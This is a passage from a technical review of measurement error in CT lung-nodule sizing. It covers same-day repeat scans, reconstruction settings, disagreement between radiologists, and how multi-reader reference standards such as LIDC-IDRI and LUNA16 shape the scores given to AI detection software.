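The most detailed same-day evidence on subsolid nodules concerns their diameters. In *Measurement Variability of Persistent Pulmonary Subsolid Nodules on Same-Day Repeat CT*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2016) scanned 69 patients twice within ten minutes and measured one subsolid nodule per patient. They randomly labelled one scan as the initial scan and the other as the follow-up. Readers measured the follow-up with the initial scan and its measurements beside it, as they would in practice, but did not know how much time had passed between the scans.

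| Diameter measured with callipers | Same reader for both scans | Different readers |
|---|---|---|
| Whole nodule, longest | ±1.3 mm | ±2.2 mm |
| Whole nodule, mean | ±1.3 mm | ±2.1 mm |
| Solid part, lung display setting | ±1.2 mm | ±3.7 mm |
| Solid part, soft-tissue display setting | ±0.8 mm | ±1.5 mm |

If measurement errors are normally distributed, 1 to 2% of unchanged nodules would appear to grow by more than the Lung-RADS threshold of 1.5 mm in mean diameter when the same reader measured both scans, and about 8% would when the reader changed. The solid part matters most for management but is even harder to track. On the lung setting, the error between readers was more than half the average size of the solid part.

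Kim and colleagues also asked the follow-up readers whether each nodule had grown, shrunk or stayed the same. In 30 of 276 readings, the readers reported a change that could not have happened. All 30 came from the three trainees, who were wrong in 14% of their readings. The senior radiologist called every nodule stable, so an experienced reader may recognise a measured difference as measurement error.

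Seeing the earlier measurement probably made the readers more consistent, but a reader who stays close to an earlier number will appear repeatable even if that number is wrong. Kim and colleagues cite a study of 52 subsolid nodules in which readers measured independently, and the limits of agreement between them were −2.8 to +3.3 mm.

### The QIBA profile

The Quantitative Imaging Biomarkers Alliance (QIBA), a project of the Radiological Society of North America, set technical standards for measurements on scans. Its *Small Lung Nodule Volume Assessment and Monitoring in Low Dose CT Screening* (2023) states how much error to expect if a site meets certain conditions.

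In the table below, the coefficient of variation is σ as a percentage of the nodule's volume. Multiplying it by 2.77 gives the smallest increase that a reader can call real with 95% confidence. The last two columns convert this increase to a VDT. If a nodule's VDT is longer than this, its growth is smaller than the expected error.

| Diameter on first scan | Coefficient of variation | Smallest detectable increase in volume | Slowest detectable VDT after 90 days | Slowest detectable VDT after one year |
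|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 mm | 29% | 80% | 106 days | 429 days |
| 7 mm | 23% | 64% | 127 days | 513 days |
| 8 mm | 19% | 53% | 148 days | 599 days |
| 9 mm | 16% | 44% | 170 days | 690 days |
| 10 mm | 14% | 39% | 190 days | 772 days |

These figures apply only to completely solid nodules whose shortest diameter is at least 60% of the longest. The nodule must have clear margins, and the software must outline it without manual editing. Both scans need slices no thicker than 1.25 mm, a full breath held throughout, no injected contrast, and the same scanner model, settings and kernel. The radiologist and the software must also stay the same. If any of them changes, QIBA expects larger errors.

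Even under these conditions, QIBA expects far more variation than the same-day results show. Its coefficient for a 6 mm nodule is 29%, while Bartlett and colleagues' limits imply a coefficient of about 5.6%. This is partly because QIBA allows for a wide range of scanners, including older ones, whereas Bartlett and colleagues used just one. QIBA says that better scanners can reduce the error substantially. It also acknowledges that studies have not yet fully confirmed its figures, which are based partly on simulations and expert consensus.

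ESTI's RC of 15% is close to the result from Bartlett and colleagues, but ESTI's three-month rule requires 28% growth, which is less than the smallest detectable increase at every size in QIBA's table. A site has good reason to prefer the lower estimate for well-outlined nodules if it uses a modern scanner with fixed settings, but not if it changes scanners between visits.

### Changing only the reconstruction

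To study reproducibility instead of repeatability, researchers deliberately change the imaging conditions. Reconstruction is the easiest to change because it needs no second scan, so the nodule, breath and heartbeat are exactly the same in both sets of images.

In *Artificial intelligence as an independent reader of risk-dominant lung nodules*, Mao, Heuvelmans and colleagues (2025) ran a commercial AI system, AVIEW LCS, on four versions of each screening scan from 300 people in Tianjin, China. Two radiologists agreed on each person's "risk-dominant" nodule, the one with the largest solid component, if it was solid or part-solid and measured at least 30 mm³. They found such a nodule in 111 of the 300 people. Mao and colleagues did not compare volume measurements across the four versions, but the AI's classifications differed greatly between them.

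| Result of the AI on 1 mm slices | Medium-soft kernel | Sharp kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Scans correctly identified as having a risk-dominant nodule | 86 of 111 (77.5%) | 35 of 111 (31.5%) |
| Radiologists' risk-dominant nodules that the AI detected | 97 of 111 (87.4%) | 91 of 111 (82.0%) |
| Same nodule type as the radiologists, where the AI also ranked the nodule largest | 50 of 57 (87.7%) | 11 of 62 (17.7%) |

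The AI still found most of the nodules on the sharp images but labelled many of them as calcified, which usually means benign. This accounted for 58 of the 76 scans in which it missed the presence of a risk-dominant nodule. With the medium-soft kernel, it labelled none of the 57 matched nodules as calcified. Some AI systems made the same mistake on phantom nodules, which are plastic spheres, but their unnatural smoothness cannot be the only cause.

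Increasing the slice thickness from 1 to 2 mm with the same kernel made no significant difference. The comparison between kernels somewhat favours the medium-soft one, because the radiologists had used it to decide each nodule's type, but that can hardly explain why the AI classified so many solid nodules as calcified. A repeat-scan study that used the sharp kernel both times might have found the AI highly consistent, since it could have made the same mistake on both scans.

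Other studies show how much measured volume can change with reconstruction settings. *Factors influencing the outcome of volumetry tools for pulmonary nodule analysis* (2023) includes a comparison of kernels on 66 part-solid nodules. Whole-nodule volumes differed by 13% on average, with limits of agreement from −21% to +46%. Changing the kernel between two visits could therefore produce apparent growth well above the 25% threshold. In *Effects of Different Reconstruction Parameters on CT Volumetric Measurement of Pulmonary Nodules*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2012) reconstructed 52 nodules in nine ways and found that the volumes of the smallest nodules varied most.

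### What the error does to a doubling time

Suppose a nodule measures 100 mm³ and then 120 mm³ 90 days later. Its volume doubling time (VDT) is 90 · ln 2 / ln 1.2 = 342 days, which is fast enough for referral under a 400-day cut-off. If the later measurement were 110 mm³, the VDT would be 655 days and the participant would stay in follow-up. Bartlett and colleagues found limits of agreement of −14.2 to +12.0 mm³ for nodules averaging 81 mm³, so an error of 10 mm³ is quite ordinary.

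With an RC of 15%, the measured growth of 20% is compatible with true growth of about 3% to 39%, which corresponds to a VDT of about 190 to 1,900 days. For the measurement of 110 mm³, the range includes zero growth and shrinkage. If the nodule kept doubling every 342 days and the next scan came after a year, the same measurement error would give a VDT range of only about 285 to 430 days.

Variation between repeat scans also depends on how completely the software outlines the nodule. A 100 mm³ nodule crosses the 400-day doubling-time cut-off if it appears to grow by 17% in 90 days. Gietema and colleagues' results imply, if errors are normally distributed, that fewer than 1% of unchanged nodules would cross it when outlined completely, compared with about one in six when outlined incompletely. ESTI's 250-day cut-off for three-month scans would reduce the latter figure to about one in 18, and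 would keep the nodule in the example above in follow-up whether it measured 110 or 120 mm³.

### Repeatable but wrong

Subtracting one scan's measurement from the other's cancels both the true volume and the bias b, so a coffee-break study cannot detect the bias. Software that always measures volumes as 20% too large would have an RC of zero and could still put nodules on the wrong side of a size cut-off every time.

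Good repeatability doesn't guarantee that software can detect growth, either. A program that reported 100 mm³ for every nodule would be perfectly repeatable but would never detect growth. If software used its outline from the earlier scan as the starting point for the later one, it might reduce random differences but also hide some real growth. A coffee-break study would show only the improvement, because no nodule grows between its scans.

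Phantoms can reveal a constant bias, at least on simple shapes, and tissue diagnoses can show whether the nodules that software measures as fast-growing are cancers, as in the UKLS analysis of AI growth measurements. But neither shows whether the software has drawn the right boundary around a particular patient's nodule, so researchers usually rely on expert readers for that.

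## How much expert readers disagree

Two radiologists who measure the same nodule on the same scan often get different sizes, which researchers call inter-reader variability. Intra-reader variability is the difference between one radiologist's repeated readings of the same scan, usually made weeks apart. Both affect evaluations of AI, because when researchers score software against a reader's measurements, the reader's errors count against the software.

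### Sources of disagreement

When radiologists measure nodules with callipers, their disagreement starts with the choice of slice. In *Interobserver Variability in Manual Versus Semi-Automatic CT Assessments* (Zacharias and Svahn, 2024), three radiologists measured 26 solid nodules of about 3 to 10 mm. A mark on the screen showed them where each nodule was, but each radiologist chose which plane and slice showed its longest diameter. All three chose the same plane for only 12 of the 26 nodules.

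Readers then have to decide where the nodule ends. One reader measured a very small nodule as 2.8 × 2.8 mm by hand and 3.7 × 3.2 mm with semi-automated software. For a sphere, that difference in mean diameter means 87% more volume. Spiculated nodules are harder still, because the reader has to judge how much of the spikes to include. A reader measured one as 9.4 × 5.2 mm by hand, a mean of 7.3 mm, and as 9.5 × 6.8 mm after correcting the software's outline, a mean of just over 8 mm. Under Lung-RADS, the manual diameter leads to another scan in six months, and the software diameter leads to one in three months.

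A blood vessel next to the nodule can cause a much larger difference. In one case from the same study, the software's first outline included part of a vessel and gave a volume of 431 mm³. After a reader corrected the outline, the volume was 142.8 mm³. Under the 2017 European scheme, a reader who accepted the first outline would refer the participant to a specialist team, while one who corrected it would ask for a repeat scan.

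Readers who disagree about a nodule's type end up measuring different things, because the Lung-RADS category of most part-solid nodules depends on the size of the solid part. In *Observer variability for Lung-RADS categorisation of lung cancer screening CTs*, van Riel, Jacobs and colleagues (2018) describe a new nodule that one reader called solid and small enough for a routine scan a year later. Six others called it part-solid. Five of them measured its solid part at more than 4 mm, which calls for diagnostic work-up, and the sixth measured it at less than 4 mm.

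Semi-automated software removes the choice of slice but adds the choice of whether to correct its outline. Zacharias and Svahn told all three readers to correct any outline that did not fit the nodule. One reader changed 24 of the 26 outlines, another 19, and the third only 10. (The paper's abstract gives the lowest rate of correction as 62%, but that is the share of outlines the third reader left alone.)

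In Korea's national screening project, radiologists at different hospitals used the same computer-assisted reading system. *Variability in interpretation of low-dose chest CT* (Hwang, Goo and colleagues, 2021) compared the hospitals' results with a later central reading. By the NELSON criteria, 23.1% of results were positive at the hospitals and 37.0% at the central reading. The coefficient of variation between hospitals (the standard deviation of their positive rates divided by the mean) was 0.25 for the hospitals' own readings and 0.12 for the central reading. The researchers attributed the variation to differences in how hospitals used the system.

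### Callipers and semi-automated volume

For manual diameter measurements, Snoeckx and colleagues give limits of agreement of ±1.4 mm when the same reader measures twice and ±1.7 mm between readers. This variability depends heavily on the nodule's margin. In *Influence of lung nodule margin on volume- and diameter-based reader variability*, Han, Heuvelmans and colleagues (2018) studied 100 solid nodules from the NELSON trial, 25 for each type of margin. Three radiologists measured the diameters by hand, and the researchers compared the variability of those diameters with that of semi-automated volumes.

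The third column below gives the share of unchanged nodules that would appear to grow by more than the Lung-RADS threshold of 1.5 mm just because a different reader measured them. It assumes that the differences between readers are normally distributed and average zero.

| Margin | Manual mean diameter, limits between readers | Unchanged nodules with apparent growth over 1.5 mm | Semi-automated volume, limits between readers |
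|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | ±1.9 mm | 6% | within ±25% |
| Lobulated | ±2.0 mm | 7% | within ±25% |
| Spiculated | ±3.5 mm | 20% | ±28% |
| Irregular | ±4.5 mm | 26% | ±27% |

With semi-automated volume and NELSON's 25% threshold, the same calculation gives a false-growth rate of only about 4% for spiculated and irregular nodules. The diameter figures may understate false growth with callipers, because some readers measured consistently larger than others, by up to 1.2 mm on average. If a reader who measures small read the first scan and one who measures large read the next, false growth would be more common than the table shows.

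In *Intra- and Inter-Reader Variations in Lung Nodule Measurements*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022) compared the variation between readers with the variation in repeat measurements by the same reader. Two radiologists, each with more than ten years' experience, measured 83 nodules, and one of them repeated every measurement a week later.

| Measurement | Same reader, a week apart | Two readers |
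|---|---|---|
| Longest diameter, by hand | −6.2% to +5.2% | −10.6% to +7.7% |
| Volume calculated from that diameter | −18.3% to +15.3% | −31.4% to +22.7% |
| Semi-automated volume | −4.1% to +4.6% | −20.9% to +18.9% |

The software made each reader's repeat measurements very consistent, but it improved agreement between different readers much less. A reader who clicks on the same spot and corrects outlines the same way each time will get nearly the same volume, even if that volume is wrong.

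Readers agreed more closely on larger nodules when they measured manually. The limits between readers for the longest diameter were −13.6% to +9.6% for nodules under 6 mm and −5.5% to +1.3% for those of 8 mm or more, although only 13 nodules were that large. Size and location had less effect on agreement for semi-automated volume. The limits between readers for volume were −19.2% to +17.6% for nodules surrounded by lung, −21.4% to +16.1% for those next to vessels and −22.3% to +21.9% for those next to the pleura.

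Many papers summarise agreement with a correlation coefficient, which can hide differences of this size. For the isolated nodules, Chen, Huang and colleagues report an intraclass correlation between readers of 1.000, the highest possible value, even though the readers' volumes could differ by almost 20%. The intraclass correlation compares disagreement between readers with the variation in size among the nodules. Volumes in the study ran from about 5 to more than 2,400 mm³, so a 20% error on a small nodule barely changes the coefficient. Zacharias and Svahn found rank correlations of 0.98 to 0.99 for volume, although their three readers obtained the same volume for only three of the 26 nodules. Rank correlation compares only the order in which readers place the nodules by size, so it would be the same if one reader doubled every volume.

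### Identical volumes from the same software

Other researchers have found almost perfect agreement. In *Effect of Nodule Characteristics on Variability of Semiautomated Volume Measurements*, Wang, van Klaveren and colleagues (2008) analysed 4,225 solid nodules from NELSON, each measured by a local reader and a central one. The two volumes were identical for 86% of the nodules and differed by more than 25% for only 2%.

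But the readers used the same program, and the researchers left out anyone who had changed its outlines by hand, which removed two of the 13 local readers and 252 nodules. The remaining data mostly compared the software's results from two slightly different mouse clicks. The program grows a spherical template from the point the reader clicks and uses it to cut the nodule away from its surroundings. Clicks in different places usually lead to the same cut on a smooth, isolated nodule, but often don't on an irregular one. The readers' volumes were identical for 90% of smooth nodules but only 34% of irregular ones, and for 91% of nodules surrounded by lung but 70% of those attached to vessels.

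*Pulmonary Nodules Detected at Lung Cancer Screening* (Gietema, Wang and colleagues, 2006), an earlier NELSON analysis, compared two readers' unedited volumes for 430 nodules, all surrounded by lung. The volumes matched for 383 nodules. The researchers attributed 35 of the 47 mismatches to the nodule's shape or margin, most often an irregular margin. The other 12 nodules were under 30 mm³, and the software had left out their outermost voxels.

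The researchers did not examine the 383 matching nodules in this way. If the software had left the same voxels out of both measurements of a nodule, the volumes would have matched and both would have been too small.

### Growth and management category

Whether readers agree that a nodule has grown depends partly on how growth is defined. Lee and colleagues had two thoracic radiologists measure 14 nodules, eight solid and six part-solid, with the same semi-automated program. Their limits of agreement were −2.9 to +2.6 mm for diameter and −85.5 to +107.4 mm³ for volume. The part-solid nodules probably account for much of the spread in volume, since those in the full study averaged 1,075 mm³ and the solid ones 168 mm³.

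The researchers measured agreement about growth with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of cases on which the readers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would be expected to agree by chance, given how often each reader gives each answer. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Definition of growth | Nodules on which readers agreed | Kappa (95% confidence interval) |
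|---|---|---|
| Volume up by at least 25% | 12 of 14 | 0.70 (0.32 to 1.00) |
| Mean diameter up by more than 1.5 mm | 9 of 14 | 0.05 (−0.48 to 0.59) |
| Judgement by eye | 8 of 14 | 0.28 (−0.03 to 0.58) |

For diameter, the readers agreed on 64% of the nodules, but they would have agreed on about 62% by chance. The software calculated the diameters from the same outlines as the volumes, so calliper technique can't explain the low kappa. With only 14 nodules, the intervals overlap and the definitions can't be ranked. When two radiologists judged all 115 nodules in the study by eye, they agreed on 89.6% (kappa 0.59), far more than in the small sample. They agreed even more often on whether to refer the patient for diagnosis (93.0%, kappa 0.80).

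In the same-day study by Kim and colleagues, readers agreed about 92% of the time on whether a subsolid nodule was pure ground-glass or part-solid. But most of the nodules were pure ground-glass, so readers would often have agreed by chance, and the kappa, which corrects for this, was only 0.66.

Radiologists agreed poorly on follow-up advice before Lung-RADS existed. *Lung cancer: interobserver agreement on interpretation of pulmonary findings at low-dose CT screening* (2008) reports on 16 radiologists reading scans from the NLST. On average, 82% of reader pairs agreed on whether a scan was positive, but the kappa for follow-up advice on positive scans was 0.35. Some radiologists reported more than twice as many nodules as others.

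In a study by van Riel and colleagues, three radiologists and four senior residents used callipers to assign Lung-RADS categories to 160 NLST scans. Their mean kappa was 0.67. Pairs of readers chose different categories in 29% of comparisons, and in 8% of all comparisons the recommended follow-up times were at least nine months apart. One reader measured a benign nodule at 9 mm, five measured it at 6 or 7 mm and one at 5 mm, so the recommended wait could be three, six or twelve months. Disagreement was probably more common than in routine screening, because the researchers chose equal numbers of scans from each category, while most routine scans are clearly negative.

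In 74% of the disagreements, the two readers had based the category on different nodules. Where they had chosen the same nodule, the disagreement was over diameter in 207 of 250 cases, type in 37 and growth in 6. Most disagreements therefore did not come from measurement, which may be why measurement software improves agreement only slightly. In *Application of computer-aided diagnosis for Lung-RADS categorization in CT screening* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2022), five radiologists read 200 scans with and without such software. Disagreements over size fell from 5.1% of reader pairs to 3.1%, but kappa rose only from 0.60 to 0.65.

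Readers disagree less when the nodules have already been found for them. In *Lung nodule detection and potential impact on guideline-based management*, two radiologists judged whether each of 265 nodules found by software needed action, and they disagreed on 16 (6%).

### Repeat readings in the Québec dataset

One radiologist with four years' experience drew the reference outlines in LUCQUE, the Québec screening dataset, marking the nodules voxel by voxel. To see how stable those outlines were, Topalis and colleagues had the same radiologist read 51 of the scans again at least four months later. A first-year resident also read them. The comparison covers nodules of at least 34 mm³ in one reading or the other.

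| Compared with the radiologist's first reading | Same radiologist, second reading | First-year resident |
|---|---|---|
| Nodules marked in both readings | 56 | 32 |
| Marked only in the first reading | 6 | 29 |
| Marked only in the comparison reading | 21 | 7 |
| Median Dice score (middle half of scores) | 0.81 (0.77–0.87) | 0.73 (0.64–0.80) |

An AI system that exactly reproduced the radiologist's second reading would have 21 false positives and six missed nodules in 51 scans when scored against the first reading. The resident's results are a less useful benchmark because they reflect both differences of opinion and inexperience.

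Topalis and colleagues do not give limits of agreement for volume, and the Dice score is a poor substitute. If the smaller mask lies entirely inside the larger one, the score is 2V₁/(V₁ + V₂), which rearranges to

V₂/V₁ = (2 − Dice) / Dice

With a Dice score of 0.81, the larger mask could therefore have 47% more volume than the smaller. If one reading were the dataset's median of 89 mm³, the other could be 131 mm³, which is above the European cut-off of 100 mm³ and could change the participant's follow-up. Two spherical masks of exactly 89 mm³ would get the same score if they were offset by 0.7 mm, about the width of a voxel, but that disagreement would not affect follow-up.

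### What reader error does to an AI's score

Suppose a nodule has a true volume T, the AI measures it as T + e_A, and the reader measures it as T + e_R. The difference between them is e_A − e_R. If σ_A and σ_R are the standard deviations of the two errors, the variance of the difference is

σ_D² = σ_A² + σ_R² − 2ρσ_Aσ_R

The correlation ρ is zero if the errors are unrelated and positive if the AI and the reader tend to be wrong in the same direction. With no average bias, the limits of agreement are ±1.96σ_D.

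This example assumes an error of 10% for the AI and 15% for each reader. The reader figure is a plausible middle value. If readers' errors are independent, the results from Chen, Huang and colleagues imply about 7% for semi-automated volume, and the calliper limits of ±1.7 mm imply about 23% for the volume of an 8 mm nodule. Against one independent reader, the standard deviation of the difference between AI and reference (σ_D) is √(10² + 15²) = 18.0%. Averaging three independent readers divides their variance by three, so σ_D falls to √(10² + 15²/3) = 13.2%.

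| What the AI is compared with | Standard deviation of the difference | Limits of agreement |
|---|---|---|
| The true volume | 10.0% | ±20% |
| One reader, independent errors | 18.0% | ±35% |
| Mean of three readers, independent errors | 13.2% | ±26% |
| One reader, errors correlated with the AI's at 0.6 | 12.0% | ±24% |
| Mean of three readers, all errors correlated at 0.6 | 9.2% | ±18% |

The AI is equally accurate in every row. Independent reader error makes it look less accurate than it is, and averaging several readers reduces this effect. A similar effect may explain why, in *Fully Automated AI-Based Lymph Node Measurements in Chest CT*, the AI's lymph node measurements differed significantly from those of some individual readers but agreed well with a reference built from several readers.

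Shared error has the opposite effect. In the fourth row, one reader whose errors resemble the AI's gives narrower limits than three independent readers. In the last row, the AI appears closer to the readers than it is to the truth, because averaging the readers cannot remove an error they all make. The value of 0.6 is only an illustration, but the identical volumes in the NELSON analyses show that readers who accept the same program's outlines can share almost all of their error.

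In AI studies, the software used to make reference measurements can affect how closely they agree with the AI or with each other. For part of the data in *Human and AI collaboration for pulmonary nodule segmentation* (2026), a radiologist marked the centre of each nodule, and a neural network combined with older image-processing methods then drew preliminary masks. An AI system that draws nodule edges in a similar way could score well against references that start from these masks, even where both are wrong. In the kernel study by Mao and colleagues, one radiologist measured nodules with Siemens software and the other with AVIEW LCS, the product whose AI was under test. Using two programs makes the readers more independent of each other, but the difference between their measurements then includes a difference between the programs.

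With two readers, researchers can try to work out the AI's own error from the three pairwise comparisons:

σ_A² = ½ · [Var(A − R₁) + Var(A − R₂) − Var(R₁ − R₂)]

In the example with independent errors, this formula gives ½ · (325 + 325 − 450) = 100, and the square root is the correct error of 10%. If all the errors correlate at 0.6, it gives ½ · (145 + 145 − 180) = 55, or an error of 7.4%. Researchers cannot tell from the formula whether the errors are shared, so they have to judge that from how the readers made their measurements.

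### "Within the range of human readers"

Agreement within the range of human readers, which is often claimed for AI software, is weak evidence of accuracy if that range is wide. Two independent readers with 15% random errors have limits of agreement of ±42%. Software with no random error that measured every nodule 12% too large would differ from a reader by −17% to +41%, which is inside those limits. It would also classify every negative nodule between about 90 and 100 mm³ as indeterminate.

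Two AI systems can also both fall within the range of human readers while putting many people in different categories. The seven readers in the study by van Riel and colleagues called between 44% and 61% of the scans positive. An AI system that called 45% positive and another that called 60% positive would both be within that range, but they would disagree about at least 24 of the 160 people. Adding a less experienced reader can widen the range but not narrow it, which can make it easier for an AI system to fall within it.

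A narrow range of disagreement can also mislead if readers agree because they share software. If two readers each have errors of 15% that correlate at 0.6, their 95% limits of agreement are ±26%. An AI with an independent error of 10% would be more accurate than either reader, but its limits of agreement with each of them would be ±35%, so it would appear to fall outside the human range.

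## Turning several reads into one reference

Pathologists rarely examine small nodules, so researchers who want a better reference than one reader's opinion usually combine the opinions of several readers. *Gold standards and expert panels* (Miller, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, 2004) describes a unanimous or majority decision by an expert panel as the common substitute when the gold standard is unknown. The same set of outlines can put a nodule above or below a threshold, depending on the rule for combining them.

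### One expert, a mean or a median

The simplest reference is one expert's measurement, which has all of that expert's errors. With several readers, researchers can average the volumes, which reduces independent errors, or take the median, which limits the effect of one outlier. Suppose three readers measure a nodule as 88, 92 and 130 mm³, and the third measurement is high because the reader included part of a vessel. The mean is 103 mm³ and the median is 92 mm³, so only the mean is above the European cut-off of 100 mm³.

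An average volume has no shape. To check where AI software drew a nodule's boundary, researchers have to combine the readers' masks.

### Voting on each voxel

The usual way to combine masks is a majority vote, also called the 50% rule, which keeps the voxels that at least half of the readers marked. A stricter rule, the intersection, keeps only the voxels that every reader marked, and a looser one, the union, keeps every voxel that any reader marked.

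Suppose three readers' masks have volumes of 90, 105 and 130 mm³, and each smaller mask lies wholly inside the next larger one. All three readers agree on 90 mm³, at least two agree on 105 mm³, and the union of the masks is 130 mm³. The table shows how an AI system that measures the nodule as 98 mm³ would score.

| Rule | Reference volume | European category | AI's volume error | AI's category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
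| Every reader | 90 mm³ | Negative | +9% | Correct |
| Majority | 105 mm³ | Indeterminate | −7% | Wrong |
| Any reader | 130 mm³ | Indeterminate | −25% | Wrong |

The AI's volume is closest to the majority reference, but against that reference the result is a negative misclassification, because the AI classifies the nodule as negative and the reference volume is at or above the threshold. Against the strict-agreement reference, the volume error is slightly larger, but the AI's category is correct.

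If an odd number of readers draw nested masks, each fitting inside the next larger one, the volume of the majority-vote mask is the median of their volumes. Real masks also differ in position, so the vote can give a volume that no reader measured. Suppose three readers agree on a core of 90 mm³ and each adds a different 15 mm³, perhaps a different spike of a spiculated nodule. Every reader measures 105 mm³ and would call the nodule indeterminate. But only one reader marked each of the extra voxels, so the majority mask is 90 mm³ and the reference is negative. In such cases, the median volume is a safer reference for the size category, even if researchers use the voxel vote to check the boundary.

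The reference volume can also depend on how ties are handled. If a fourth reader's mask of 95 mm³ is added to the nested example, the voxels that at least two readers marked total 105 mm³, and those that at least three marked total 95 mm³. *Human and AI collaboration for pulmonary nodule segmentation* used nodules that at least three radiologists had outlined and kept every voxel that at least two had marked, which is a majority when a nodule has three outlines but only half when it has four.

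### Weighting readers by reliability

A majority vote treats all readers as equally reliable. STAPLE (Simultaneous Truth and Performance Level Estimation) instead estimates how reliable each reader is and weights the votes accordingly. It starts with a guess at each reader's accuracy and calculates the probability that each voxel belongs to the nodule. It then compares every reader with that provisional nodule, updates the accuracies, and repeats both steps until the numbers settle. The probability for one voxel is

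P = π·a / [π·a + (1 − π)·b]

Here π is the probability, before considering the marks, that the voxel is part of the nodule, a is the probability of this pattern of marks if it is, and b is the probability of the same pattern if it is not.

Suppose π is 0.5, reader A labels 95% of voxels correctly, and readers B and C each label 70% correctly. If B and C mark a voxel and A does not, then a = 0.05 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.0245 and b = 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0855, which gives a 22% probability that the voxel belongs to the nodule. STAPLE leaves the voxel out, although two of the three readers marked it.

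STAPLE's weakness is that it estimates reliability from agreement between readers, without outside information about who is right. If two readers accept the same program's outline and a third carefully removes a vessel from it, STAPLE may estimate that the third reader is less reliable. Ross, Miller and colleagues (2007), in *An analysis of early studies released by the Lung Imaging Database Consortium*, applied STAPLE, union and intersection to radiologists' outlines of lung nodules from 41 CT scans.

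STAPLE also works on one image at a time and needs several outlines of each. *Disentangling Human Error from the Ground Truth in Segmentation of Medical Images* (Zhang, Tanno and colleagues, 2020) replaces it with two linked neural networks that learn from a whole set of images. One network estimates the true outline, and the other estimates each reader's habits, such as drawing outlines too wide. Because a reader's habits recur from image to image, the method can work even with one outline per image.

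Many combinations of a true mask and reader habits would explain the same outlines equally well. To choose among them, Zhang and colleagues added a term to the training objective that makes the estimated readers as unreliable as the data allow. Their method outperformed other ways of combining labels on three sets of medical images, including one of lung nodules, especially when there were few outlines and readers disagreed widely. However, it assumes that readers err independently, so it may keep an error that most of them share.

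### Letting the panel discuss

Readers can also discuss a case until they agree. In *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021) compared discussion with voting on 1,100 chest radiographs, ordinary X-ray images on which nodules are much harder to judge than on CT. Two separate panels of three radiologists read every image. Each radiologist first gave an independent opinion. The panel then exchanged anonymous written comments for up to two rounds and settled any remaining disagreements by majority vote. Anonymity was meant to stop a vocal reader from leading the others.

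The researchers measured how well the two panels agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no reliability. For nodules, agreement was 0.18 between single readers, 0.37 between the panels' majority votes and 0.33 after discussion. Agreement fell after discussion because one panel tended to settle on "possible nodule" where the other chose "absent". For fractures, discussion raised agreement from 0.64 to 0.74, and accepting any fracture that one reader had seen raised it to 0.75. Readers who miss a fracture usually recognise it once a colleague points it out, but they can still disagree about a faint nodule after discussing it.

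These figures show how reproducible a panel's answer is, not whether it is right.

### How four radiologists read LIDC-IDRI

LIDC-IDRI, the best-known public collection of CT scans with outlined lung nodules, does not force its readers to agree. It holds 1,018 scans from 1,010 patients, mostly from routine hospital care. Researchers still use it; *Quantifying the Resolution Ceiling of Prototype-Based Few-Shot Segmentation on Sub-Centimetre Pulmonary Nodules*, for example, took its reference masks from the collection in 2026.

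Four experienced chest radiologists read each scan in two phases. In the blinded phase, each worked alone, outlined every nodule of at least 3 mm, and marked smaller nodules and other abnormalities with a point. In the unblinded phase, each saw the other three readers' anonymous marks next to their own and could add, delete or change marks. The readers did not have to agree, and the database keeps all four final opinions.

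Armato, McNitt-Gray and colleagues (2007), in *The Lung Image Database Consortium (LIDC)*, examined what the second phase changed on the first 30 scans.

| | Blinded phase | Unblinded phase |
|---|---|---|
| Marked as a nodule of at least 3 mm by any reader | 71 | 59 |
| By at least two readers | 42 | 42 |
| By at least three readers | 27 | 30 |
| By all four readers | 24 | 27 |

The share of nodules with full agreement rose from 34% to 46%, but more than half of that rise came about because the total number of nodules fell. Twelve lesions that only one reader had called a nodule were no longer called nodules, while the number with full agreement rose by only three.

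The readers clearly influenced each other. On 350 occasions, a radiologist marked a lesion of some kind that they had left unmarked in the first phase. Armato and colleagues could not tell how many of these the radiologists had overlooked and how many they had seen and dismissed. On 29 lesions, the only radiologist who had made a mark withdrew it after seeing that no colleague agreed, while at least one colleague added a mark after seeing the first one.

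After both phases, a developer could still choose anywhere from 27 to 59 nodules as targets for software to find. The researchers called a gold standard for this task "unattainable".

### The same reader against different "truths"

How the reads are combined affects the score of anyone tested against the resulting reference. In *Assessment of Radiologist Performance in the Detection of Lung Nodules* (2009), Armato, Roberts and colleagues had four chest radiologists independently mark nodules on 25 scans. They then built references from pairs and trios of readers and scored the remaining readers against them. The number of "true" nodules ranged from 15 to 89 across these references.

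One of the readers, radiologist A, marked 63 nodules. Each row below compares these same marks with a reference that uses a different rule to combine the other three readers' reads. Sensitivity is the share of reference nodules that A found.

| A nodule counts if marked by | Nodules in the reference | Found by A | Sensitivity | A's false positives per scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the other three | 78 | 50 | 64% | 0.52 |
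| At least two | 43 | 35 | 81% | 1.12 |
| All three | 15 | 15 | 100% | 1.92 |

A stricter rule leaves mainly the more obvious nodules in the reference, so sensitivity rises, but more of A's other marks count as false positives. The reference also depends on who is on the panel. Radiologist C marked only 20 nodules, and any unanimous panel that included C had at most 17 in its reference.

Adding readers also widens the gap between the nodule counts produced by the strict and loose rules. In the data from Armato, Roberts and colleagues, the average number of nodules marked by at least one reader rose from 71 for pairs to 83 for trios, while the average number marked by all readers fell from 29 to 20. Describing the reference readers only as "several experts" therefore omits information needed to interpret a study's sensitivity.

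Researchers sometimes have good reason to use a loose rule. *Development and performance evaluation of a deep learning lung nodule detection system* accepted any nodule that at least one of two radiologists had marked, to avoid omissions. This rule suits a test of whether software helps doctors miss fewer nodules, but it also lets one radiologist's mistaken mark into the reference.

### LUNA16 and the nodules it set aside

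LUNA16 is a public competition for nodule-detection software, built on 888 of the LIDC-IDRI scans. Setio, Traverso and colleagues (2016), in *Validation, comparison, and combination of algorithms for automatic detection of pulmonary nodules*, describe how the organisers turned the radiologists' marks into a reference. They first merged marks that lay close together and averaged the readers' diameters. (Averaging diameters is not the same as averaging volumes. Spheres 5 and 7 mm wide have a mean diameter of 6 mm, which corresponds to 113 mm³, but a mean volume of 123 mm³.)

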